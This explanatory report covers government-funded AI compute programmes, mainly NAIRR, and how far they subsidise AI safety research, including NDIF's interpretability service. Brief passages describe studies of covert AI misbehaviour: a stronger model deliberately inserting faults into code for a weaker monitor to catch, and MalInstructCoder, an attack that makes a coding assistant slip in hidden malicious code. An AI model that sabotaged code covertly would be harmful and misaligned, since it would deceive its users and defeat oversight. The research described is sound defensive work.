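# Public Research Compute as a Subsidy for AI Safety Work

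## What public research compute is and how it could subsidise safety work

Public research compute is computing capacity that a government pays for or arranges and then offers to researchers free or below cost. Governments have run supercomputers for physics and weather forecasting this way for decades. More recently, several have bought machines built for artificial intelligence, or have persuaded companies to donate time on theirs, because work on large AI models takes more hardware than most universities can afford. The best-known programs are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation leads, the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR), and EuroHPC, the European joint undertaking that buys supercomputers and awards time on them.

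AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including the harm that might follow if people lost control of very capable ones. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train models, look inside them and try to provoke bad behaviour under controlled conditions, which requires the same chips that everyone else in the field uses. A government that gives researchers time on these chips could therefore subsidise safety work, whether or not it intends to. How much this helps depends on how much of the time goes to safety projects and whether the machines are big enough for the experiments.

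### Machines and units

An AI supercomputer is a large set of AI chips, wired together on one site so that they can work on a single job. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first made for drawing images but also suit the matrix multiplication that dominates AI computation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 such systems, each of which had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it first ran. That threshold rose quickly, because the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. The leader in March 2025, Colossus, owned by the company xAI, had 200,000 chips, with hardware costing about $7 billion. Companies' share of the capacity in the dataset, which covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share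 fell below 20%.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a job is measured in total FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second; one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. A speed means little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The same chip works faster on 16-bit numbers, which are good enough for most AI training, than on the 64-bit numbers of traditional scientific computing. Colossus could reach 200 exaFLOPS (2 × 10^20 operations per second) at 16-bit precision, or about 10^15 operations per second per chip. One such chip could therefore perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Real jobs achieve only a fraction of that peak, called the utilisation.

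Most programs award time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example from teaching. If 150 students each use a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, the course needs 3,000 GPU-hours. The slides then convert this to 96,000 "service units", because the machine charges 32 units per GPU-hour. EuroHPC states some of its awards in node-hours, a node being a server that usually holds several GPUs. An hour on a chip from 2017 is also worth much less than an hour on a chip from 2023, though both count as one GPU-hour. Because of these differences, comparing headline totals across programs takes some care.

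### From call to expiry

Researchers who want computing time usually start with a call, a public notice of what is on offer and who can apply. UKRI, the UK's national research funder, offered about 8 million GPU-hours on the British supercomputer Isambard-AI in its *AI open access call* (2026). Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours for use over six or twelve months. The total would cover five projects at the maximum request or 160 at the minimum.

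Applicants next write a proposal, which for NAIRR can be at most three pages. According to Dahan and colleagues, it should read as a request for resources, not as a grant application. It sets out the goal, the computing method, the arithmetic behind the number of hours, the help applicants need and the team's experience. Missing arithmetic is a common reason proposals fail.

At EuroHPC, the centres that host the machines then assess whether the project can technically run. UKRI has used a trial instead. It expects applicants for one of its larger routes to have already run something on the machines. If they haven't, it treats the first month as a test and withholds the full award until the work proves feasible at scale.

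Peer review follows, and the process varies considerably between programmes. NAIRR sends each proposal to at least two reviewers, in rounds about a month apart. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) sets three criteria (excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation) and makes awards in the order proposals arrive. In the 2026 UK call, applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Each received up to five, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline forfeited their own application. UKRI then sorted proposals into three tiers and allocated hours to the top tier first, then to the middle tier by partial lottery until the hours ran out.

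An award, or allocation, is a fixed amount of computing time to be used within a fixed period. At NAIRR, a committee with a member from every provider matches successful proposals to machines and may grant less time than requested. Applicants hear back within three months and need another one to three weeks to get set up. NAIRR allocations expire after twelve months, and those from EuroHPC's science call expire after six. The UK government reserves the right to pause projects when urgent national needs arise.

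Small, quick routes to compute matter more to safety groups than their size suggests, because a group that wants to probe a model released last week cannot wait three months for an answer. Under the Gateway route, UKRI (2025) gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months after a staff member considers whether the project is in scope, whether access would add value, and whether the compliance papers raise any concern. EuroHPC's smallest route has no peer review. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access*, staff check eligibility and technical fit and decide within two working days.

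### What a program can give

Researchers can receive commercial cloud credits as well as time on public machines. When NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024, the federal government put in $30 million, and companies added donations in kind. *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, lists $20 million in credits on Microsoft's Azure cloud, $24 million of computing on NVIDIA's cloud, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Cloud credits let a researcher rent commercial machines at the donor's expense, so this support lasts only as long as the donor is willing to provide it. By January 2026, the NAIRR slides listed the cloud offers of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as paused.

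Credits are also an expensive way for a government to buy computing. *New Report Details Costs and Structure National AI Research Resource*, an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites the institute's own estimate that federal machines cost a seventh as much as subsidised commercial credits. The estimate is some years old. It also assumes continuous use, so a public machine that sat idle half the time would save much less.

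For many studies, access to commercial models is more useful than chip time. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, argued for providing such access in 2022, while a task force was still designing NAIRR. Studying a finished model costs far less than training one. They estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in the language model GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of computing, whereas Google had spent between $9 million and $17 million to train its model PaLM. They therefore wanted NAIRR to let researchers spend their compute budgets on models that companies host and open to outsiders through a programming interface, or API. An ordinary API returns only a model's outputs, so it is of little use to researchers who study the model's internal workings. Anderljung and colleagues thought that hosts could allow remote study of those workings without giving the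 model away.

The last form is staff help. Getting a program to run well on hundreds of chips takes specialised skill, and European users can get help from EPICURE. IT4Innovations' *How to Access European Supercomputers in 2026* describes EPICURE as a support project that helps users optimise code, find its slow parts and spread it over more of the machine.

These programs seldom give money. UKRI, for example, provides compute but no cash. Under UK subsidy law, a small non-academic safety lab doing what the rules class as industrial research may receive compute worth at most 70% of its project's eligible costs, and must cover the rest itself. Universities are exempt from this limit.

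An award of access also does not guarantee that researchers can use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) coded the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to advanced AI, including NAIRR. Six did not state how long access lasts, and eight or nine left it unclear whether a researcher could start without further action by the university. Lavinda's own case involved a donated 25-seat workspace for an AI model. University policy required a review even for free tools, and 18 days after the request nobody had made a decision. This is one request at one university, but programs that count awards would not notice such a delay.

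### Two senses of safety work

How much of this support goes to safety depends heavily on what counts as safety work. In the narrow sense, it is research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), oversight of AI systems, interpretability (the study of how trained models work internally), and tests for dangerous capabilities. One project might search a language model's internal activity for a signal that it is about to give an answer it has the information to recognise as false. Another might test whether a weaker model reviewing a stronger model's code can catch faults that the stronger model deliberately inserted.

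The broad sense includes all of that, plus reliability, robustness, privacy, fairness and security. A team that checks whether a cancer-detection model keeps its accuracy on scans from unfamiliar hospitals does safety work only in the broad sense. So does a team that looks for ways to stop a model from revealing personal records in its training data. Both projects are worth doing, but neither bears much on whether people could keep control of a highly capable system.

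Official language tends not to distinguish between the broad and narrow senses of AI safety. The first call of the NAIRR Pilot, in 2024, gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed among its aims controlling bias, resisting adversarial attacks, and ensuring that models obey safety guarantees. A single bullet point covered both interpretability and privacy. A count of projects under that heading would therefore use the broad sense, and could be large even if few of the projects were safety work in the narrow sense.

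Some projects are harder to classify because they overlap with ordinary AI development. Suppose a project trains a model on human ratings so that it follows instructions more faithfully. Its aim is alignment, so it belongs in the narrow count. But it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell, and a company might have paid for it anyway. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats this overlap as a practical obstacle to any rule that sets compute aside for safety, because safety research is hard to tell from capability research and legitimate safety research can advance capability.

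### The subsidy argument

Free compute almost automatically lowers the cost of all research that uses it, including safety research. It shifts the mix of research towards safety only if safety projects get a larger share of the free compute than their existing share of research, which free compute does not itself ensure. People who argue that public compute helps safety often overlook this second step.

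Suppose researchers in a country already use 100 units of compute, 5 of them for safety work in the narrow sense, and the government adds 100 free units. If it spreads them in the existing proportions, safety work gets 5 more units. It could instead reserve 20 for safety and leave 80 for everything else.

| | Safety work | Other AI research | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 5 | 95 | 5% |
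| 100 free units in existing proportions | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| 100 free units, 20 reserved for safety | 25 | 175 | 12.5% |

The even spread doubles the compute for safety. That is a gain if the amount of safety research matters, but not if safety research has to keep pace with the rest of the field, whose compute also doubles. The reserve increases safety compute fivefold and safety's share of the total by two and a half times, but other research receives 80 new units instead of 95.

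These figures slightly overstate what the reserve provides. If safety groups stop buying the 5 units they used to pay for, their total is 20 rather than 25, though they have money left over for salaries. If they have projects ready for only 12 of the reserved units, the reserve provides only 12.

Cary's comment to the NAIRR task force, *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, asked that the resource support research into safety, security, privacy and equity, as well as developers whom the market neglects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) later made the first full case for subsidising safety work with public compute. It argues that markets underpay for public goods, including safety knowledge. Data and algorithms can be free to all, since one person's use takes nothing from another's. Compute, however, is "rivalrous"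 because a chip-hour used by one project is unavailable to others. Somebody has to decide who gets it, and academic and nonprofit projects often lose when they bid against rich companies.

Sastry and colleagues approve of broad programs that widen access, but think targeted ones may work better where a government wants particular technologies. This follows from differential technological development, the idea that society can lower the risks of new technology by bringing forward the inventions that protect against them. Such inventions are somewhat urgent because the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability falls every year. Abilities that only a few large machines can produce today will later be available to people no regulator can monitor, so Sastry and colleagues would first use the large machines to prepare defences.

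They caution that compute is of little use without people skilled enough to use it, and that free compute needs oversight because academics can also do reckless research. They also note that many economists would rather give cash than goods, since recipients know best what they lack. The argument for cash is persuasive for safety work because a group short of engineers gains little from another 100,000 GPU-hours.

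*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model in which a general compute subsidy can reduce safety. In the model, competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. When they all pay the same price for compute, a higher price makes the outcome safer if and only if a 1% rise in safety spending changes safety by more than a 1% rise in performance spending does. Where that holds, cheaper compute for everyone reduces safety. A large enough subsidy to a single developer, by contrast, can raise safety to any level. The model describes companies in a race, not university groups applying for compute time, so it can't be used to estimate the size of any effect at NAIRR.

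Gan considers the question within a single AI company, where any extra compute for safety must come from capability research or paying customers. According to this analysis, a fixed safety share has little downside, even when the company commits to it before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless the safety work also advances capability. As examples of proposed shares, Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had then secured, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A public machine has no paying customers, so compute for safety comes out of medicine or fusion research.

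More recent versions of the argument treat compute as a way to buy research labour, because AI systems now do a growing share of research. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends winning over the people who allocate compute, so that the most important protective applications are among the first to receive large amounts of automated research. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, urges funders to back projects that could spend $100 million or more on automated safety work. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2026 that if automated AI research crosses set danger thresholds, government should encourage companies to move compute and staff from that research to safety and resilience, or to wider use of existing AI. If agents can do much of the work, the shortage of skilled people is a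 weaker objection to a compute subsidy than it was in 2024. The sums are also far larger than an ordinary academic allocation.

A public program can favour safety work through the wording of its call, the scoring of proposals, or a reserve like the one in the table. The first NAIRR Pilot call used wording. It gave priority to projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, while others "may secondarily be considered", but it set no fixed share. The 2026 UK call scored proposals on their fit with priority areas such as fusion energy, materials science and medical research. Safety was not a priority area, so an interpretability team would have had to apply under "AI for scientific discovery".

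## The US National AI Research Resource

NAIRR began in 2020, when Congress asked for a task force to study whether a national resource for AI research was feasible. According to NSF, the task force had twelve members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations, and finished its work in April 2023. The program opened in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) describes the pilot as a result of President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a phrase NSF also used as the theme of its first call.

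The pilot has run past its planned two years and has now supported more than 800 research projects. Safety was once its theme, but NSF no longer mentions it by name in the focus areas.

### The Operations Center

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run the NAIRR Operations Center, which is meant to turn the pilot into a lasting national service. NSF is paying $35 million for this over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*), and the Texas Advanced Computing Center is San Diego's partner. The Operations Center will coordinate the organisations that supply computing, build a single national portal, train and support users, and take over work that separate teams now do for the pilot.

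NSF's 2025 invitation to bid, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, bars the center from spending this money on the machines that run research projects. The center may operate only ancillary equipment that helps people reach those machines. It also may not do its own research or hold competitions to choose which machines join NAIRR.

The award averages $7 million a year and adds no GPU-hours, so any benefit to safety research must come from making the existing hours easier to get and use. That could help small groups, which have few staff to spare for applications and setup. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

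New hardware has to come from other budgets. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million program of state and regional hubs, which will widen access to compute and data for scientific discovery. The Texas center is also building a much larger academic facility, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) put its cost at about $457 million and expected it to begin operating in fiscal year 2027. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas center, said the facility would provide the infrastructure NAIRR users will need to work at scale.

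### How the calls changed

The first call closed on 1 March 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR Pilot*. Applicants had to explain how their work contributed to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and reviewers judged how well it fitted that goal. The pilot's list of suitable aims began with testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems. A team working on dangerous-capability tests, interpretability or alignment could have described its project in nearly the same terms as the call.

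This advantage lasted for one round, after which safety proposals competed on equal terms with those in other fields. NSF opened its next call on 6 May 2024, the day it announced the first awards. *NAIRR Program*, published by ALCF, the Argonne computing facility that hosts some of the machines, lists thirteen focus areas for that call. Eight cut across disciplines, such as combining AI with simulations, and five are particular domains: "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", cancer treatment, advanced manufacturing, climate, and farm, water and power infrastructure.

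By September 2025 NSF had cut the list to six areas, which *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) marked as updated. Safety appears in none of them. The closest area is for AI methods that enable scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". Read strictly, this covers only work that does both, which would exclude an interpretability study with no use in science. Reviewers may well read it more loosely, and a safety team could also apply under the area for open-source tools and models. The remaining areas are automation, sensitive data, simulations and workforce training. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) presented the same six areas in June 2026.

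NSF reworded NAIRR's overall goals during the same period. In July 2024, *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Overview* (Antypas and Suarez, 2024) listed "Advance trustworthy AI" as one of four goals. By April 2025 the goal was to advance public trust in AI, which concerns people's attitudes more than the systems. Since September 2025 it has been to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust". Interpretability researchers have benefited because NSF now names their field in its goals, but the wording that once covered alignment and oversight is gone. Evaluation appears only among the example uses, as benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust".

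Safety's biggest loss of priority, from main theme to one of thirteen areas, came in May 2024 under President Biden, whose executive order had supplied the theme. The change of administration in 2025 therefore can't explain all of the decline, though NSF now cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as the basis for NAIRR's next phase, and Bruch links the Operations Center to the Genesis Mission, a White House program to speed up science with AI.

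Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NSF is also adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* now lists NAIRR under that heading.

### How NSF selects projects

Reviewers judge proposals on six criteria, which have barely changed since the first call: fit with the focus areas, readiness to start and likelihood of early progress, feasibility of the method, need for NAIRR's resources, the team's relevant experience, and justification for the amount requested. Dropping the word "safety" from the focus areas makes a safety proposal harder to pitch but does not bar it, because NSF may still accept projects outside those areas. The criteria do not cover whether the research could do harm, although Sastry and colleagues had warned that academics can also use free compute recklessly.

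NAIRR now has four access routes. The main research route requires the usual three-page proposal and offers up to twelve months, up from six in the first call. Start-Up projects run for up to three months on one machine. Applicants complete a form, can attach one page, and get an answer within two weeks. A classroom route covers teaching, and Deep Partnerships are close collaborations with particular companies, with varying topics and deadlines. The Start-Up route is probably the best place to start for a safety group new to NAIRR, because a short trial produces the measurements reviewers expect in a full request.

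NAIRR set no upper limit on requests in 2024, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A sample request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent shows what a well-prepared academic team might want. The team knew from earlier work that one training run of its model took about 500 hours on an A100, a GPU from 2020. It planned 200 runs and split them between two machines, asking for 50,000 GPU-hours on one and 25,000 hours on specialised AI chips on the other. The 50,000 GPU-hours alone equal the smallest request that UKRI allowed in its 2026 open call.

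Some of NAIRR's rules affect safety work in ways that NSF may not have intended. Projects must share their results openly, which suits interpretability but is awkward for dangerous-capability evaluation, where researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold details. Companies that donate resources sit on the committee that matches projects to machines. Applicants can ask to keep their proposals hidden from these companies only if they want solely government-funded resources, so a team that wants a company's credits to look for faults in that company's model cannot.

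NAIRR also expects applicants to have funding for the research itself, which favours established laboratories. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributes privacy software to the pilot, reports figures from the program's first annual meeting in February 2025. The most research-intensive universities had made 69% of requests, other institutions 22%, and nonprofits 5%. Independent safety organisations are often nonprofits, so few of them can have applied.

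Successful applicants do get some engineering help. In June 2025 NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) extra money for this, and PSC planned to assign a specialist to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine. For a safety group with good ideas but no supercomputing experience, a specialist may be more useful than additional computing hours.

### Capacity and demand

At the start, one old supercomputer supplied most of NAIRR's capacity. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated that the six systems available in April 2024 had a combined speed of 3.77 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, the leading AI chip of the time. (At 10^15 operations per second, the speed each chip in Colossus can reach, the figure would be closer to 3,800.) Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of the total, and the Department of Energy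 planned to shut it down that October. The other five systems totaled about 0.47 exaFLOPS, or roughly 600 H100s by CSET's conversion.

Few researchers could use Summit even while it ran, because a project had to be large enough to use at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 of its 27,500 GPUs. Of the first 35 projects, 27 went to NSF-funded systems, and NCSA, the supercomputing center in Illinois, reports that most of those received time on its Delta machine. Delta supplied only about 4% of the capacity in CSET's estimate. The headline figure of 5,000 H100s is therefore a poor guide to the compute a typical project could use.

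CSET also estimated how much computing NAIRR had awarded, multiplying the hours listed for each project in June 2024 by the speed of the hardware. Projects had received about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours. After excluding 750,000 hours that NAIRR had not assigned to a particular system, CSET calculated a total of 3.2 × 10^24 operations, enough in principle to train GPT-3.5 once. All six systems running together at full speed could have done the same work in ten days, but most were already busy with other research, and NAIRR projects received only part of their time.

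NSF has since added newer chips. By September 2025 researchers could apply for time on five systems with H100s or the related GH200:

| System | Location | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas | 608 |
| DeltaAI | Illinois | 456 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue | 80 |
| Total | | 1,360 |

At 16-bit precision these chips could reach about 1.4 exaFLOPS, three times what the first systems offered without Summit but little more than a third of what they offered with it. NSF has also paid for 208 GH200s at the Illinois center through the pilot, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*, and the total may already include some of them. Researchers can also apply for about 870 A100s and some 1,200 older or smaller GPUs. These numbers cover whole machines, though NSF also allocates time on some of them through other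 programs. Even if NAIRR had every H100-class chip in the table to itself, it would have less than 1% as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025.

Demand far exceeds this. By the February 2025 meeting, researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours. The 1,360 newest chips would have to run nonstop for more than eight years to supply that much. The comparison is rough, because applicants asked for time on many kinds of chip and some may have asked for more than they needed.

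There is no good figure for hours awarded to compare with the 100 million. CSET's 3.3 million covers only awards listed by June 2024, eight months before the meeting. Antypas reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects in April 2025, which is a more favourable ratio, but approval does not guarantee all the hours requested. NAIRR could therefore have approved over half the projects while supplying a much smaller share of the hours. Resources were already short in the first round. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* quotes NSF's director as saying that 50 projects had passed review but the pilot did not yet have the resources for all of them.

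The number of research projects has grown quickly since then, to more than 250 by February 2025. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts more than 600 research teams in 2026, and NSF had supported over 800 research projects by the time it announced the Operations Center. Bruch's higher figure of about 900 includes educators.

### What companies donated

Companies supply much of what NAIRR gives out. At the end of March 2025, 266 projects had resources from federal agencies and 172 had resources from industry, and some had both. NVIDIA pledged the largest donation with a stated value, $30 million in support, mostly cloud computing that is now on pause. The company also promised software licences and training workshops. NSF lists no requirement that any of this go to safety research.

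Voltage Park, a cloud company, joined later and donated one million hours on H100s, enough to run 114 chips continuously for a year. NSF said the donation would support projects in "science, engineering, health, climate, and more". Safety researchers can apply for these hours, but none are reserved for them.

OpenAI was the only donor on NSF's list to set aside compute or credits for safety. It pledged up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and up to $250,000 in access for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic, despite its focus on safety, gave access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change.

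OpenAI's $1 million in safety credits makes up less than 2% of the roughly $57 million in donations to which NSF attaches a dollar value. The share for safety could be lower, because the same credits also cover studies of societal impacts. Still, $1 million buys a good deal of work with finished models. Another sample request rated excellent by Michael and Middelkoop sought $16,000 in OpenAI credits to answer queries for a year on a public data portal with about a million monthly users. The safety credits would pay for about 60 such projects. Like any ordinary API access, they would be of almost no use for interpretability research.

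Other donors offered material that safety researchers could use, but did not reserve compute for them. IBM contributed datasets and benchmarks for evaluating safety and trust. Microsoft's cloud credits came with tools for research on fairness, reliability, privacy and security, which is safety work in the broad sense. Researchers in any field could apply for the credits, however.

### How much of the work is on safety

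NSF does not appear to have published how much of NAIRR goes to safety research. In April 2025 Antypas presented a chart of allocated compute by science category, in A100-equivalent hours, but such categories do not separate alignment from other computer science research.

Nobody seems to have worked out the share, although it could be done from public records. NAIRR posts the lead researcher, title, abstract and allocated resources for each project. A researcher could sort the abstracts by both senses of safety work, convert the allocated hours to equivalent hours on a common chip, and add them up.

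The projects that officials choose to mention give a much rougher idea. The first 35 awards included language model safety and security, privacy and federated models (which train on data held in several places), synthetic data that protects privacy, the security of medical images, and deepfake detection. They also included permafrost mapping, aquatic science and the identification of farm pests. UCSF (2024) also reports a model trained on clinical notes, and the University of Utah reports a study of compressed language models. These are ten projects or topics, some of which may cover more than one award.

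The table sorts the projects on these lists and three later ones by stated aim, using a narrow and a broad definition of safety work. The broad column includes the projects in the narrow one. Projects that use AI in medicine or farming count in neither.

| List | Projects or topics | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements of the first 35 awards, 2024 | 10 | 0 or 1 | 5 or 6 |
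| NSF's highlights, April 2025 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| NSF's two-year review, 2026 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| University of Utah's awards, June 2026 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

"Language model safety and security" is the uncertain case in the narrow column because it could mean alignment work or ordinary computer security. Deepfake detection is the uncertain case in the broad column because it protects people from what AI produces but doesn't make AI systems safer. The rows overlap, with the Utah study of compressed models appearing in three, so adding them up would count some projects more than once.

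The first row probably overstates safety's share of the 35 awards, because officials pick highlights that suit their current priorities and the Department of Energy was promoting safety in May 2024. The Utah list is more useful because it reads like a plain inventory, with a data platform and an education project among its eight entries. But it covers only one university, which has its own $100 million initiative on responsible AI. All four rows also count projects, and one large award could use more GPU-hours than a dozen small ones. The lists therefore support only loosely the conclusion that safety in the broad sense has been a substantial part of NAIRR's work and safety in the narrow sense a small part.

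Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR machines to study AI coding assistants. They developed MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could make an assistant insert hidden malicious code while its output still looked normal. NSF reports that the team uncovered a new security risk, in which attackers target the AI system itself and not the software it writes. This is security research, and so safety work in the broad sense, but alignment researchers also want to know whether a model that appears to behave well is covertly doing something else.

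The Utah study, led by Vivek Srikumar, received 20,000 hours on Delta in the first round. Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run, and Srikumar's group tests whether the compressed models remain accurate, reliable and robust. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators across* describes this as a first step towards evaluating such models and reports no findings yet. If the award is in GPU-hours, it would run 28 chips for a month. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a different machine for his own research. An academic safety project can evidently do well by NAIRR's standards with very little compute by an AI company's standards.

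Hubble, an open-source tool developed at the Max Planck Institute and the University of Southern California, helps researchers study how and why language models memorise their training data. Memorisation can lead a model to reproduce personal information or copyrighted text. NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* credits the pilot with making the work possible. The project is motivated by privacy and copyright, but studying how a model stores its training data is close to interpretability research.

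AI safety projects in the narrow sense are harder to find. Daniel Brown at the University of Utah has an award for "Detecting Misalignment and Ensuring Robustness in LLMs", so NAIRR does support research explicitly labeled as alignment work. The only clear example in NSF's two-year review is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which uses DeltaAI to let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

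## The National Deep Inference Fabric

Most NAIRR projects receive time on chips and have to set up their own models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), built by a team at Northeastern University, gives researchers access to large models that are already running. Inference means running a trained model. NDIF hosts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and lets researchers read and change the values a model computes on its way to an answer. This supports interpretability research, which is safety work in the narrow sense, so NDIF is probably the closest thing in the United States to public compute built for safety research.

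NSF announced a $9 million award for the project in May 2024. Northeastern University (2024) described it as infrastructure that did not yet exist anywhere. Safety was one purpose among many. NSF expected benefits for medicine, neuroscience, linguistics and the humanities, and its program director for NDIF said the platform would also help researchers explore what makes language models safe and secure.

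*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for the service partly on a survey of 184 interpretability papers. The survey recorded the largest open-weight model in each paper and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better ones were available. The survey doesn't show whether researchers chose weaker models because of cost or because small models are easier to analyze. But a team that wants to study a large model must first solve the engineering problem of spreading it over many chips.

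### How an experiment runs

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers, changes it and passes it on. Interpretability researchers insert their own code between layers to record the numbers, or to alter them and see how the model's answer changes.

Researchers using NDIF start on their own computers. NNsight, a free Python library from the same team, fetches an outline of the model that fits on a laptop because it omits the parameters. The researcher then writes a short block of code, called a trace, that specifies which internal values to read, change or keep.

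Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. The trace sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10 while the model processes the words "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the output, so that the model produces, for instance, "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes three lines of code, and adding `remote=True` sends the intervention to NDIF.

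An NDIF server passes the request to the chips that hold the chosen model. Each chip has a slice of the parameters, receives the whole experiment and runs its part. The researcher's code runs at the chosen points as the model processes the prompt. NDIF then collects the values the researcher marked for saving and returns them to the laptop.

The 2024 paper defines this procedure with graphs. The model is a graph C = (V, A, E), where V contains values, A operations and E the arrows between them. The experiment is a smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Arrows called "getters", in V × A′, carry values from the model into the experiment, and "setters", in V′ × A, carry results back. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can use a value from layer 10 to change layer 20 but not layer 5 in the same run, because the model has already passed layer 5.

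This design also lets strangers share a model safely. An experiment changes only its own run, not the stored model, so the next user gets the original model. Garçon, an internal system Anthropic built earlier for the same kind of research, lets researchers run arbitrary code on the model. That makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

NNsight has since moved somewhat closer to Garçon's approach. In June 2025 NDIF announced a version that can run any code inside a trace, and PyPI's *nnsight* page for the current release describes ordinary Python running in step with the model. This gives researchers more flexibility, but the paper's argument for safe sharing no longer holds as written, and the service presumably needs other protections against hostile code.

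### What sharing saves

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists 96 GB of memory per GPU for DeltaAI, the Illinois machine that NSF chose for the project. Since 810 ÷ 96 is about 8.4, the parameters alone need at least nine GPUs. DeltaAI has four GPUs per node, so a team that had to reserve whole nodes would need twelve.

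Suppose ten teams want to study this model. They could share one copy that runs day and night, or each could keep its own copy loaded for eight hours a day, 20 days a month.

| | One shared copy | Ten separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for parameters | 810 GB | 8,100 GB |
| Minimum number of 96 GB chips | 9 | 90 |
| GPU-hours in a 30-day month | 6,480 | 14,400 |

Ninety chips would be about 15% of DeltaAI. Sharing cuts the number of chips by 90% but GPU-hours by only a little over half, because the shared copy also occupies its chips at night and at weekends. On these assumptions, each separate team uses 1,440 GPU-hours a month, so the shared copy would save compute once five teams need it but waste compute with only one or two users.

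Sharing a model saves memory and loading time but not computation. Ten experiments still require ten runs, and heavy users can slow one another down. Interpretability research suits sharing because many experiments are very short. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a task may run for a fraction of a second, and the researcher then usually needs much longer to study the result. A team with its own copy would leave nine expensive chips idle in the meantime.

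Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared loading time with the time taken by activation patching, a standard technique that copies an internal value from one model run into another to see whether it changes the answer. On a node with four H100s, NNsight took about six seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to patch a batch of 32 examples. Even for this fairly small model, loading took about 18 times as long as the experiment.

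They then compared local and remote use on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF already had the models loaded and added a roughly constant communication delay, so remote use was faster from about 3 billion parameters upward. The largest model in this test was only a sixth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

NDIF was about as fast at ordinary inference as Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. It was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send internal values to the researcher's computer and back, whereas NDIF makes the change where the model runs.

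### Hardware and models

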